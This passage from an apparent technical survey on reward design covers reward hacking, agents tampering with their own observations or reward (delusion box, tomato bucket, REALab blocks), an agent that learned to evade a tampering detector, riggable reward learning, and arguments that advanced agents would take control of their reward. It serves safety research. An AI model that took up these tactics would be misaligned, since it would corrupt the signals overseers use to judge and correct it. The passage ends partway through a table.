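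Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view. It delivers the real diamond if it is rewarded only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. But Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that whoever wrote that reward already knew the solution and could have programmed the agent directly. Giving the cleaning robot a reward of 1 for choosing "clean" has the same weakness. It produces the right action in the original office and the wrong one in an office that is nearly always clean.

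A useful reward would indicate when the task is complete and leave the agent to find out how to complete it. Everitt and colleagues note that the reward can be withheld until the history of actions and observations makes success clear, which gives the agent a reason to produce evidence of success. This works only if the observations sometimes reveal progress. The number of possible histories is another obstacle. With three actions and two readings available at each step, there are up to 60 million histories after only ten steps, so a designer needs a compact rule for grading them.

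### Rewards on the belief

A reward can depend on the agent's belief instead of its history. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief cannot contain more information than the history it is based on, so a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based reward can. They also propose belief-based rewards as a remedy for agents tampering with their observations.

A reward that is linear in the belief, as $\rho$ is, amounts to a reward on the real states, and $\rho$ itself reproduces the true objective. A nonlinear reward can also pay the agent for how much it knows. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, introduced the name ρ-POMDP for a POMDP with a reward of this kind. Their main example is

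$$\rho_{\text{ent}}(b) = \log_2 |S| + \sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. This is zero when all states are equally likely and highest when the agent is certain of the state. With two states, it ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose the cleaning robot receives this reward after it has acted and read its camera. Cleaning scores 0.80 after its penalty, because it leaves the robot certain that the office is clean. Doing nothing scores 0.40, and covering the camera scores −0.05. The robot makes the right choice, but only because cleaning happens to remove its uncertainty. If it could also tip a bin onto the floor for a penalty of 0.10, it would do that instead, because it would then be certain that the office was dirty. Tipping the bin would score 0.90 under this reward but −0.10 under $J$.

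Some tasks call for certainty. A surveillance system has to locate an intruder, and a doctor has to reach a diagnosis. Araya-López and colleagues mention the search for a hidden object, which an agent can complete by ruling out every other location, without seeing the object. They also consider the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a well-defined problem should have an ordinary state reward. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. Someone who orders a survey of unknown terrain may not yet know what decisions the map will be used for.

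In many cases, a reward on beliefs is mathematically equivalent to a reward on states and actions. Suppose the agent must guess the state after every step and earns 1 if it is right. Its best guess is the most probable state, so its expected reward is $\max_s b(s)$, which is nonlinear in the belief $b$ even though it comes from an ordinary reward on states and guesses. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) cites a proof that the same conversion works for every reward that is convex and piecewise linear in the belief. The entropy reward is curved, but rewards of this kind can approximate it as closely as required.

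Convexity also makes planning easier. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is convex in the belief, the best achievable value is too, so standard POMDP algorithms need only small changes. It also means that, as with ordinary rewards, an observation that carries no penalty never lowers the agent's expected value.

Other rewards can favor knowing less. Thomas and colleagues want to plan for a medical or home-automation system that should learn some facts about a person while learning as little as possible about confidential ones. They also consider a museum guard who earns reward only when the probability of a visitor's most likely location exceeds a threshold. Neither reward is convex, so they plan by simulating many futures and estimating the belief in each from a sample of states.

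That estimate can take a lot of computation. In *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) note that for common entropy estimators, doubling the number of sampled states quadruples the computation. Their planner updates the previous estimate whenever it adds a sample, which reduces the computation by orders of magnitude. In their experiments, it found better policies than earlier methods. One use is active localisation, where a robot moves to find out where it is.

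Most applications combine a reward for information with a reward for the task, so the designer must decide how to weight them. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, derive the weight from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as statistical inference. The agent's reward for an observation is the expected fall in entropy, measured with natural logarithms, and this reward always has a weight of 1.

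They compared their agents with planners that looked equally far ahead but counted only the task reward. In a grid world with 64 cells, the bonus raised the success rate from 2.5% to 66.5%. It helps because it compensates for short-sighted planning. An agent that plans far enough ahead can do well on $J$ without it, as in the tiger problem.

The fixed weight can also make an agent gather too much information. Cooper and Velasquez report that this happened in a test problem where mistakes carried small penalties. Across five problems, the weight that earned the most task reward was 1 in two and 0.5 in three. The effect of a given weight also depends on the units of the task reward. In the tiger problem, an agent with a lead of two gains only 0.035 of information reward by listening again, far less than the penalty of 1. If the designer divided all the task rewards by 100, $J$ would rank every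 policy as before, but the penalty would fall to 0.01 and the information reward alone would make listening again worthwhile.

### When a higher score never means a worse result

A designer might settle for a reward that differs from the true one, as long as improving the score never makes the result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine when this is possible. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Two rewards can be unhackable even if one gives two policies the same value and the other does not.

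Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the robot's and owner's rewards form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns the robot more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no two fixed choices of rooms are ranked in opposite orders by the two rewards.

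With random policies, the robot's reward and the owner's can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and never the kitchen, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The robot's reward gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.5, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, two rewards can be unhackable, meaning free of such reversals, only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

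The reason is that a policy's value is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If $F_\pi(s,a)$ is that frequency, discounted over time, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The argument is simplest for agents that can choose between two policies at random at the start and remember the choice. Suppose $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ never conflict, and neither is constant across policies. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. If the agent follows the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise, both objectives increase linearly as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.

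Any other policy $\pi$ has the same $J$ as the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$ for some $\alpha$, and the same $J_{\text{obs}}$ as the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$ for some $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is below $\beta$, a mixture between the two has a higher $J$ than $\pi$ and a lower $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is a conflict. If $\alpha$ is above $\beta$, a mixture between the two has a lower $J$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is also a conflict. Without conflicts, $\alpha$ must therefore equal $\beta$ for every policy, so the two objectives rank all policies identically.

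This argument does not depend on what the agent can see, so it also applies to agents that act on histories. For them, the two rewards have to agree only on policies that the agent can carry out. If the cleaning robot cannot cover its lens, its policies range only from never cleaning to always cleaning, and a reward for "no mess" readings ranks them exactly as $J$ does. Adding the option to cover the lens makes the two rankings differ.

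Skalse and colleagues show that even if the agent uses only near-optimal or almost deterministic policies, every unhackable reward is either trivial or equivalent to the true one. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable reward that is neither. They recommend that designers use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validate the policy before deployment.

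Under this strict definition, a single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if no training method would ever move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a policy with a low score and an excellent true result is usually harmless because training is unlikely to find it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly every imperfect reward, but does not predict how often such rewards fail.

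In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. They also varied the agents' capability by changing network size, action precision, training length and observation noise. More capable agents often earned a higher score on the flawed reward but a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, so the drop was hard to predict from weaker agents' results. Better observations can therefore help an agent pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

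### Rewards that are good enough for ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a flawed reward because it tracks what they want in the situations they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. The substitute reward, or proxy, only has to have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations encountered by a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

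In a traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short journey times as long as cars drive as people do. An agent that maximised average speed parked its cars on the slip roads to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the cars waiting to join it never reached their destinations.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward when an agent moves from the base policy $\pi_0$ to a new policy $\pi$:

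$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{obs}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\text{obs}}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. If the expression in brackets is positive, the true reward must have improved.

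In the cleaning robot example without the penalties, suppose the base policy covers the lens 1% of the time and otherwise cleans or does nothing with equal probability. The correlation between the average reading and the true condition of the office is then 0.98. Always covering the lens raises the proxy by 0.90 standard deviations, but $\chi^2$ is 99 and the subtracted term is 1.86, so the expression in brackets is −0.96. Always cleaning raises the proxy by only 0.57 standard deviations, but the subtracted term is 0.19, so the expression is +0.38. An agent that maximised this expression would choose cleaning over covering the lens.

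If the base policy never covered the lens, the correlation would be 1, but the bound would not apply to covering the lens, because it holds only for actions that the base policy sometimes takes. A high correlation in ordinary use is therefore no evidence about behaviour that doesn't occur there.

A learned reward can have the same flaw. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward learned from human preferences as a weighted sum of how acceptable an answer really is and a feature that merely accompanied good answers in the data. In the paper's example with two possible values, the reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it makes acceptable answers less common.

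Laidlaw and colleagues tested the bound by training agents on a proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. One of their environments, a grid world, closely resembles the covered lens. A robot should water tomatoes, but it also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with values for traffic and glucose in thousands.

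| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, with a penalty on unusual action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, with a $\chi^2$ penalty on unusual states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

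Agents trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in all four environments. Adding a penalty on action probabilities, which is standard when companies train language models on human feedback, made little difference in two of them. A small change in each action can add up to a very different state. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions accounts for such changes in state, and agents trained with it did better than the base policy in all four environments.

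The size of the improvement depended on the penalty strength, which designers cannot easily choose well in practice. For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that gave the highest true reward, and finding it required measuring the true reward. Their theorem recommends a strength of $\sigma_{\text{obs}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but calculating $r$ also requires some measurements of the true reward under the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, even the best penalty closed only a small part of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

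## When does an agent gain by altering its own observations?

The robot that covers its lens and the robot that stands in a sprinkler both raise their reward by changing what they see. Whether an agent gains this way depends on how its reward is computed. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied this question in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* for agents that can replace their observations with any others they choose.

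### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. At every step the agent chooses both an ordinary action, which affects the world, and a function $d$, which the box applies to the next observation. If the environment produces $o^e$, the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. At first $d$ leaves observations unchanged. Covering the lens amounts to choosing a $d$ that turns every reading into "no mess".

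A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can set the reward to its maximum of 1. Suppose it assigns probability $P$ to the box existing. If it tries to use the box, it earns on average at least $P$ per step. If it does not, it earns some average $\bar r$ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one. Using the box is therefore better once

$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

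An agent that earns 0.5 per step without the box will use it by the time $P$ passes 0.67, and one that earns 0.9 will use it by the time $P$ passes 0.91. Either agent may start much earlier, because the derivation assumes that a world without a box would give the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as sure of the box as it needs to be.

The cleaning robot needs less certainty because it knows the rest of its environment. Suppose the cover works with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the camera unaffected. Under a reward for "no mess" readings, covering is worth $0.50 + 0.45p$ and cleaning is worth 0.70, so the robot covers the lens if $p$ is above 0.44.

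Other objectives defined on observations have the same weakness. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose reward for reaching a goal halves with every step of delay. If it could use the box to fake the evidence of success in three steps but needed eight to reach the goal, a probability of 1/32 that the box exists would be enough for it to try the box. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation would use the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

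Ring and Orseau's fourth agent earns reward by ruling out possible environments. While it uses the box, it sees only what it has written itself. Every environment that contains a box would have shown it the same thing, so it cannot rule any of them out. To learn which one it is in, it has to look at unaltered observations. They conclude that this agent may use the box occasionally but will not use it consistently. They argue this informally, for an idealised agent that already knows what its actions will do. The result is also of limited use to a designer, since an agent that only seeks knowledge has no reason to do other tasks, such as cleaning an office.

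### Two routes from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same problem with causal diagrams. They write the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state and $\Theta_t$ describes how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task. An action can then affect a reward on observations by two routes:

$$\text{action} \to S \to O \to \text{reward} \qquad\qquad \text{action} \to \Theta \to O \to \text{reward}$$

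The designer wants the agent to use the first route. Input tampering uses the second, by pushing $\Theta$ outside the range the designer intended. A robot that turns its head changes what it sees but keeps $\Theta$ within that range, while taping a picture over its lens pushes $\Theta$ outside it. Tampering can raise the reward only if the diagram has a path from the action to the reward through $\Theta$, and even then it may not.

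An agent does gain by altering its observations in the rocks-and-diamonds grid from the previous section, where it can add fake diamonds to its view of four tiles. The reward counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Each fake stays in the same place in the agent's view as the agent moves. The agent earns the most reward by collecting four fakes and then going to look at the goal area, leaving the real diamond where it was. Collecting a fifth fake would clear the fakes from its view.

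Everitt and colleagues point out that tampering is less attractive if the agent and the reward function share a sensor, because tampering may destroy information the agent needs. For the cleaning robot, covering the lens scores 0.25 more than cleaning. If covering the lens kept the robot from finding its charger, and this lowered its score by more than 0.25, it would leave the lens uncovered. A second camera for navigation would prevent that loss and make covering the lens the better choice again. The agent in Ring and Orseau's paper never faces this trade-off, since it can overwrite the reward without changing its other observations.

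### Rewarding the inferred state

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its actions and observations. It then computes its reward from the hidden states that the model considers likely:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here $h$ is the history and $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states. This is close to the belief reward $\rho$, except that the agent has to learn the model and keeps only the most probable one.

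Hibbard demonstrates the idea in a world of three on-off variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, and it can overwrite both of its observations. The hidden variable always equals the previous value of one of the visible ones, so an agent that keeps watching is always right. The variables follow a predictable pattern, apart from a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. After one overwritten observation, the agent's next guess is right 99% of the time, and after many, its guesses are no better than chance. Overwriting its observations therefore lowers its reward. Without the random disturbances, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep watching, but it would still gain nothing by overwriting its observations.

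Hibbard argues from examples, but a short calculation gives a general reason. Suppose an agent with a correct model holds belief $b$ and takes action $a$. Its average next belief, over all the observations it might receive, is

$$\sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, b'(s') = \sum_o O(o \mid s',a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s) = \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)$$

The first step holds because $\Pr(o \mid b,a)$ is the denominator in Bayes' rule and cancels. The second holds because the observation probabilities sum to 1. The result does not depend on the sensor, so an action can change the expected belief only through $T$, by changing the world. If the action does not change the world, the expected later belief equals the present one, a property that makes the belief a martingale.

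The calculation holds for any observation probabilities, so it applies to any function an agent could load into a delusion box, as long as the agent's model accounts for that function. The robot's average belief in "clean" stays at 0.50 whether it does nothing or covers the lens, so covering the lens incurs a penalty without any gain. Cleaning raises the belief to 1 because it changes the floor.

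The reward also has to be linear in the belief. Suppose the robot earns 1 whenever its belief in "clean" is at least 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0.55, because a "mess" reading would push the belief below the threshold. Cleaning is worth 0.80. Covering the lens keeps the belief at 0.50 and is worth 0.95. The robot gains by avoiding a possible "mess" reading, even though its model is correct and it isn't deceived about the floor.

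### Altering the evidence about the goal

An agent may also be unsure which reward function it should maximise, and learn this from people as it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when such an agent can gain by steering what it learns. The paper describes a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history. The process is "unriggable" if the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the average reward function it expects to end up with, which makes that average a martingale. It is "uninfluenceable" if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the history only provides evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by the same reasoning as for beliefs about the floor.

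"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. A banker earns a reward of 10 and a doctor earns 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child would learn the same fact from either parent. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose its goal by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the choice of parent doesn't change the probability of either answer. It is still influenceable, because the answer itself can depend on which parent the child asks.

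An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its reward is for winning. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead, and it does so because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because the chance that the agent ends up with a reward for a White victory is 0.5 either way.

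Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with Q-learning in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career a probability of 0.5. For comparison, a "counterfactual" agent maximises the reward function that the mother would name if asked, whether or not it asks her. The true reward in the table also uses the mother's answer.

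| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true reward | Counterfactual agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because "banker" becomes its goal only once it hears her say it. The detour lowers its reward by 0.4. In the second row, it avoids both parents and takes the money. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so the probability of "banker" should already be 0, but its learning process keeps it at 0.5 until it asks. The agent therefore gains by not asking, as a robot rewarded based on its readings gains by not seeing the mess.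 In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

Making a process uninfluenceable requires the designer to make many decisions in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that the designer may have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking, and that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A designer who wants to be able to correct the agent's goal later must therefore give up some protection against rigging.

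### Where belief-based rewards can fail

Rewarding the inferred state removes the gain from tampering only if the reward function can identify that state in the agent's model. The designer writes the reward function before the agent has learned its model, so Hibbard has the designer supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", for the agent to match to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep looking. It may also match the description to the wrong thing. In many modern agents, the belief is the unlabeled internal state of a neural network, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may earn reward by entering belief states that the reward function scores incorrectly.

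The agent's model may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note on the proposal, replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. But model errors can also reintroduce self-delusion. Suppose the cleaning robot's belief update ignores the cover and treats "no mess" from a covered lens as ordinary evidence. After two such readings, its belief in "clean" is 0.95, so covering the lens earns 0.90 after the penalty, while cleaning earns 0.80.

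Whether the robot exploits this error depends on how it chooses actions. If it plans with the same faulty model, it expects its average belief to stay at 0.5 after covering the lens, so it expects no gain from doing so. If it learns by trial and error, it will find that covering the lens earns more reward. The martingale property holds for the beliefs an agent predicts with its own model, but it holds for the beliefs the agent actually forms only if the model is correct.

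Agents usually keep training their models. An agent that foresees a change in its model may try to prevent it, because its later self would choose actions using different beliefs. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it will choose all its future actions using its current model. Their result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. However, if the model does change, the agent will have planned for a future that will not happen.

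Finally, the model may not represent the task at all. Designers often train a model to predict observations, which favors tracking a hidden feature only if that feature could affect a later observation. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent can clear its lens, so predicting well requires tracking where the real diamond is. If a robot's lens were covered permanently, a model could predict every reading perfectly without representing the floor, leaving the reward function with no information about it.

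### Agents that learned to tamper

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test of this behaviour. An agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that enters it sees every tomato as watered. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

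Leike and colleagues tested two standard deep reinforcement learning methods: A2C, which adjusts a policy directly, and Rainbow, a form of Q-learning. They trained each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both methods learned to earn a high reward by altering their observations but did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, since the agent has no way to know that the bucket is not a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler. A reward based on observations creates this identification problem, and the agent would need some other source of information to distinguish a real solution from one that only changes what it observes.

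The designers of the tomato grid wrote the opportunity to tamper into its rules. In *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the opportunity arises from simulated physics. *REALab* stores an agent's reward as the distance between two blocks in a 3D world. The agent reads its reward from the blocks, but it can also push or carry them. Moving one block corrupts a single reward, while moving the other corrupts all later rewards.

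The main task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An agent trained on ordinary rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away. An agent that imitated a demonstrator left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the value of each action and chose the action with the highest advised value at each step. It collected apples until it happened to come close to a block, then picked the block up.

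Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used the platform to test a remedy that needs no model of the environment. A supervisor scores how good an action would be, including its long-term effects, so the agent only has to maximise the next score. In the ordinary version, the supervisor scores the action the agent takes. In the decoupled version, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, $a$, and asks the supervisor to score the other, $k$.

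Suppose tampering adds some amount $c$ to whatever score the supervisor gives. The average update to the policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

where $\delta(s,k)$ is the true score. The last term splits in two because $c$ depends on the action taken and not on the one the agent asked about. Its second factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update.

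Suppose the cleaning robot's true scores are 0.80 for cleaning and 0.45 for covering the lens, and that covering adds 1 to any score. In the ordinary version, covering receives 1.45, which is higher than cleaning's 0.80. In the decoupled version, a robot that covers the lens 30% of the time adds an average of 0.30 to both scores. Cleaning then receives 1.10 and covering 0.75, so cleaning keeps its lead of 0.35.

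| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Score for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Score for a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its tampering rate is the accidental rate. Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with one-step scores, and decoupling brought tampering down to the accidental rate. With Q-learning instead of direct policy updates, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12% of episodes.

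In testing, the detector caught every episode in which a separate agent tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on favourable conditions. The scores came from a network trained with the true reward, so the supervisor already knew how to do the task. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. A robot that persuaded its supervisor to approve of covering in particular would raise the score of covering relative to other actions, and decoupling would not prevent that.

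### Does training on reward produce a reward-seeker?

The agents in these experiments were simple and could find the bucket or the blocks by trial and error. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that sufficiently advanced agents would intervene in how their reward is provided. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

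The agent's reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched, so no amount of ordinary data can show which one is the reward. The agent could find out by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

A rough calculation shows why this experiment could be attractive. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step and has 1,000 steps left. If its reward is the camera's number, the card raises its total from 600 to 1,000. If its reward is the box's number, the agent loses at most one step's reward, 0.6. The experiment is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability above about 0.15%. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent would become confident that it could control its observations, and in this example it has a reason to test whether it can. The programme also discusses ways to avoid the problem, including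 agents that plan only a short way ahead, avoid risk, or imitate people. The first and last of these are consistent with the behaviour in REALab, where the short-sighted agent tampered only when a block was within reach and the imitator did not tamper.

All of this assumes an agent that chooses actions to get reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on reward need not produce such an agent. In the methods he considers, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the environment, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, they strengthen its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later work out that a button controls its reward, but by then its decisions depend on rubbish, which pressing the button would not clear away. It might even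 avoid the button, since pressing it could train the robot to care about something else.

Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents with high reward. He replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor, and that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it above all else. Mathematical guarantees that learning converges to the reward-maximising policy typically do not apply to agents in the real world, because they require the agent to try every action, and it would not survive that. He accepts that an idealised agent defined as a reward maximiser would take control of its reward, but doubts that trained systems approach that ideal. He also expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, as some people do.

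The tomato experiment makes this less reassuring, because A2C is the kind of method Turner discusses and it learned to use the bucket. The agent did not need to have reward as its goal. Once it had entered the bucket's cell while exploring, training strengthened the behaviour. Turner anticipates this case and recommends keeping the reward button away from an agent until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. That may be hard if the agent can alter its observations in many ways, including some the designer has not thought of.

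The two arguments differ most for an agent that never tampered during training but understands that it could. Cohen's argument implies that the agent will try the card if the possible gain is large enough, while Turner's implies that it will usually carry on with the task. The tomato and REALab experiments can't show which is right, because the agents in both could tamper during training.

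## Can the true objective be learned when the reward is hidden or corrupted?

An agent with no incentive to tamper still has to learn the true reward. If it never sees its rewards, or sees false ones, it must infer the true reward from other evidence, which some environments don't provide.

### Hypotheses that no experiment can separate

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives a minimal example in which the true objective cannot be learned. At every step, an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, and always receives the same observation. In one possible world, only A leads to a state worth 1, and in the other, only B does. Because the observation never changes, the agent can never learn which world it is in. Always choosing A earns 1 per step in one world and 0 in the other. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 per step on average in both, but no learner can do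 well in both worlds.

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy that knows the environment. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the agent's expected regret is 0.5 per step forever.

Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history leaves every policy's expected total unchanged, as an earlier section showed, but it can change regret. In the example, both actions then earn 0.5. The reference policy also earns 0.5, because the new reward weights the two hypotheses equally even when the policy knows which is true. Regret therefore falls to zero, although the agent has learnt nothing. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of regret has to use the hidden reward itself.

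The remedy is to restrict which reward functions are allowed. A POMDP can assign different rewards to two states that no experiment could tell apart. Kosoy instead defines rewards on "instrumental states", each of which specifies the probabilities of all future observations for every way of acting. The reward of a mixture of two instrumental states must be the weighted average of their rewards, since the agent cannot distinguish the mixture from a lottery between them. Kosoy proves that a continuous reward function has this property exactly when some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began.

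For the cleaning robot, one reading from an uncovered camera is such an experiment. Suppose a reading of "no mess" is scored 8/7 and "mess" is scored −2/7. The average score is 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1 in a clean office and 0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0 in a dirty one, which are the true rewards. If something covers the lens permanently and the robot has no other sensor, a clean office and a dirty one are the same instrumental state, so no reward of this kind can favour the clean one.

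An experiment can also destroy what it measures. Kosoy describes an agent that uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the shape of the metal but causes the machinery to ruin it. The agent has to look occasionally to learn which levers work, then keep the shutter closed to preserve paperclips it cannot see.

Rewards can be hidden even when the state is fully visible. A robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is made of, but has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. Kosoy proves a bound on regret for problems like this if the experiments take a limited time on average and the environment has no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never recover from.

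The restriction excludes some reasonable goals. A bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its own body. Once destroyed, it observes nothing, so the worlds where the person lives and where the person dies are the same instrumental state. The reward after the robot's destruction therefore cannot depend on whether the person survives. Allowing different rewards for those worlds solves this problem but removes the guarantee that the agent can learn.

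### The price of information

Even when a suitable experiment exists, running it may require actions with high loss. Partial monitoring studies this problem for repeated choices in which actions do not affect later rounds. In each of $T$ rounds, an adversary picks an outcome and the learner picks an action. The learner then suffers a loss and receives a signal. It knows how losses and signals depend on actions and outcomes, but it never sees the loss. Regret here is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

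Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a simplified spam filter as an example:

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label as spam | 0 | 1 | Always the same |
| Label as not spam | 1 | 0 | Always the same |
| Answer "don't know" | $c$ | $c$ | Reveals whether it was spam |

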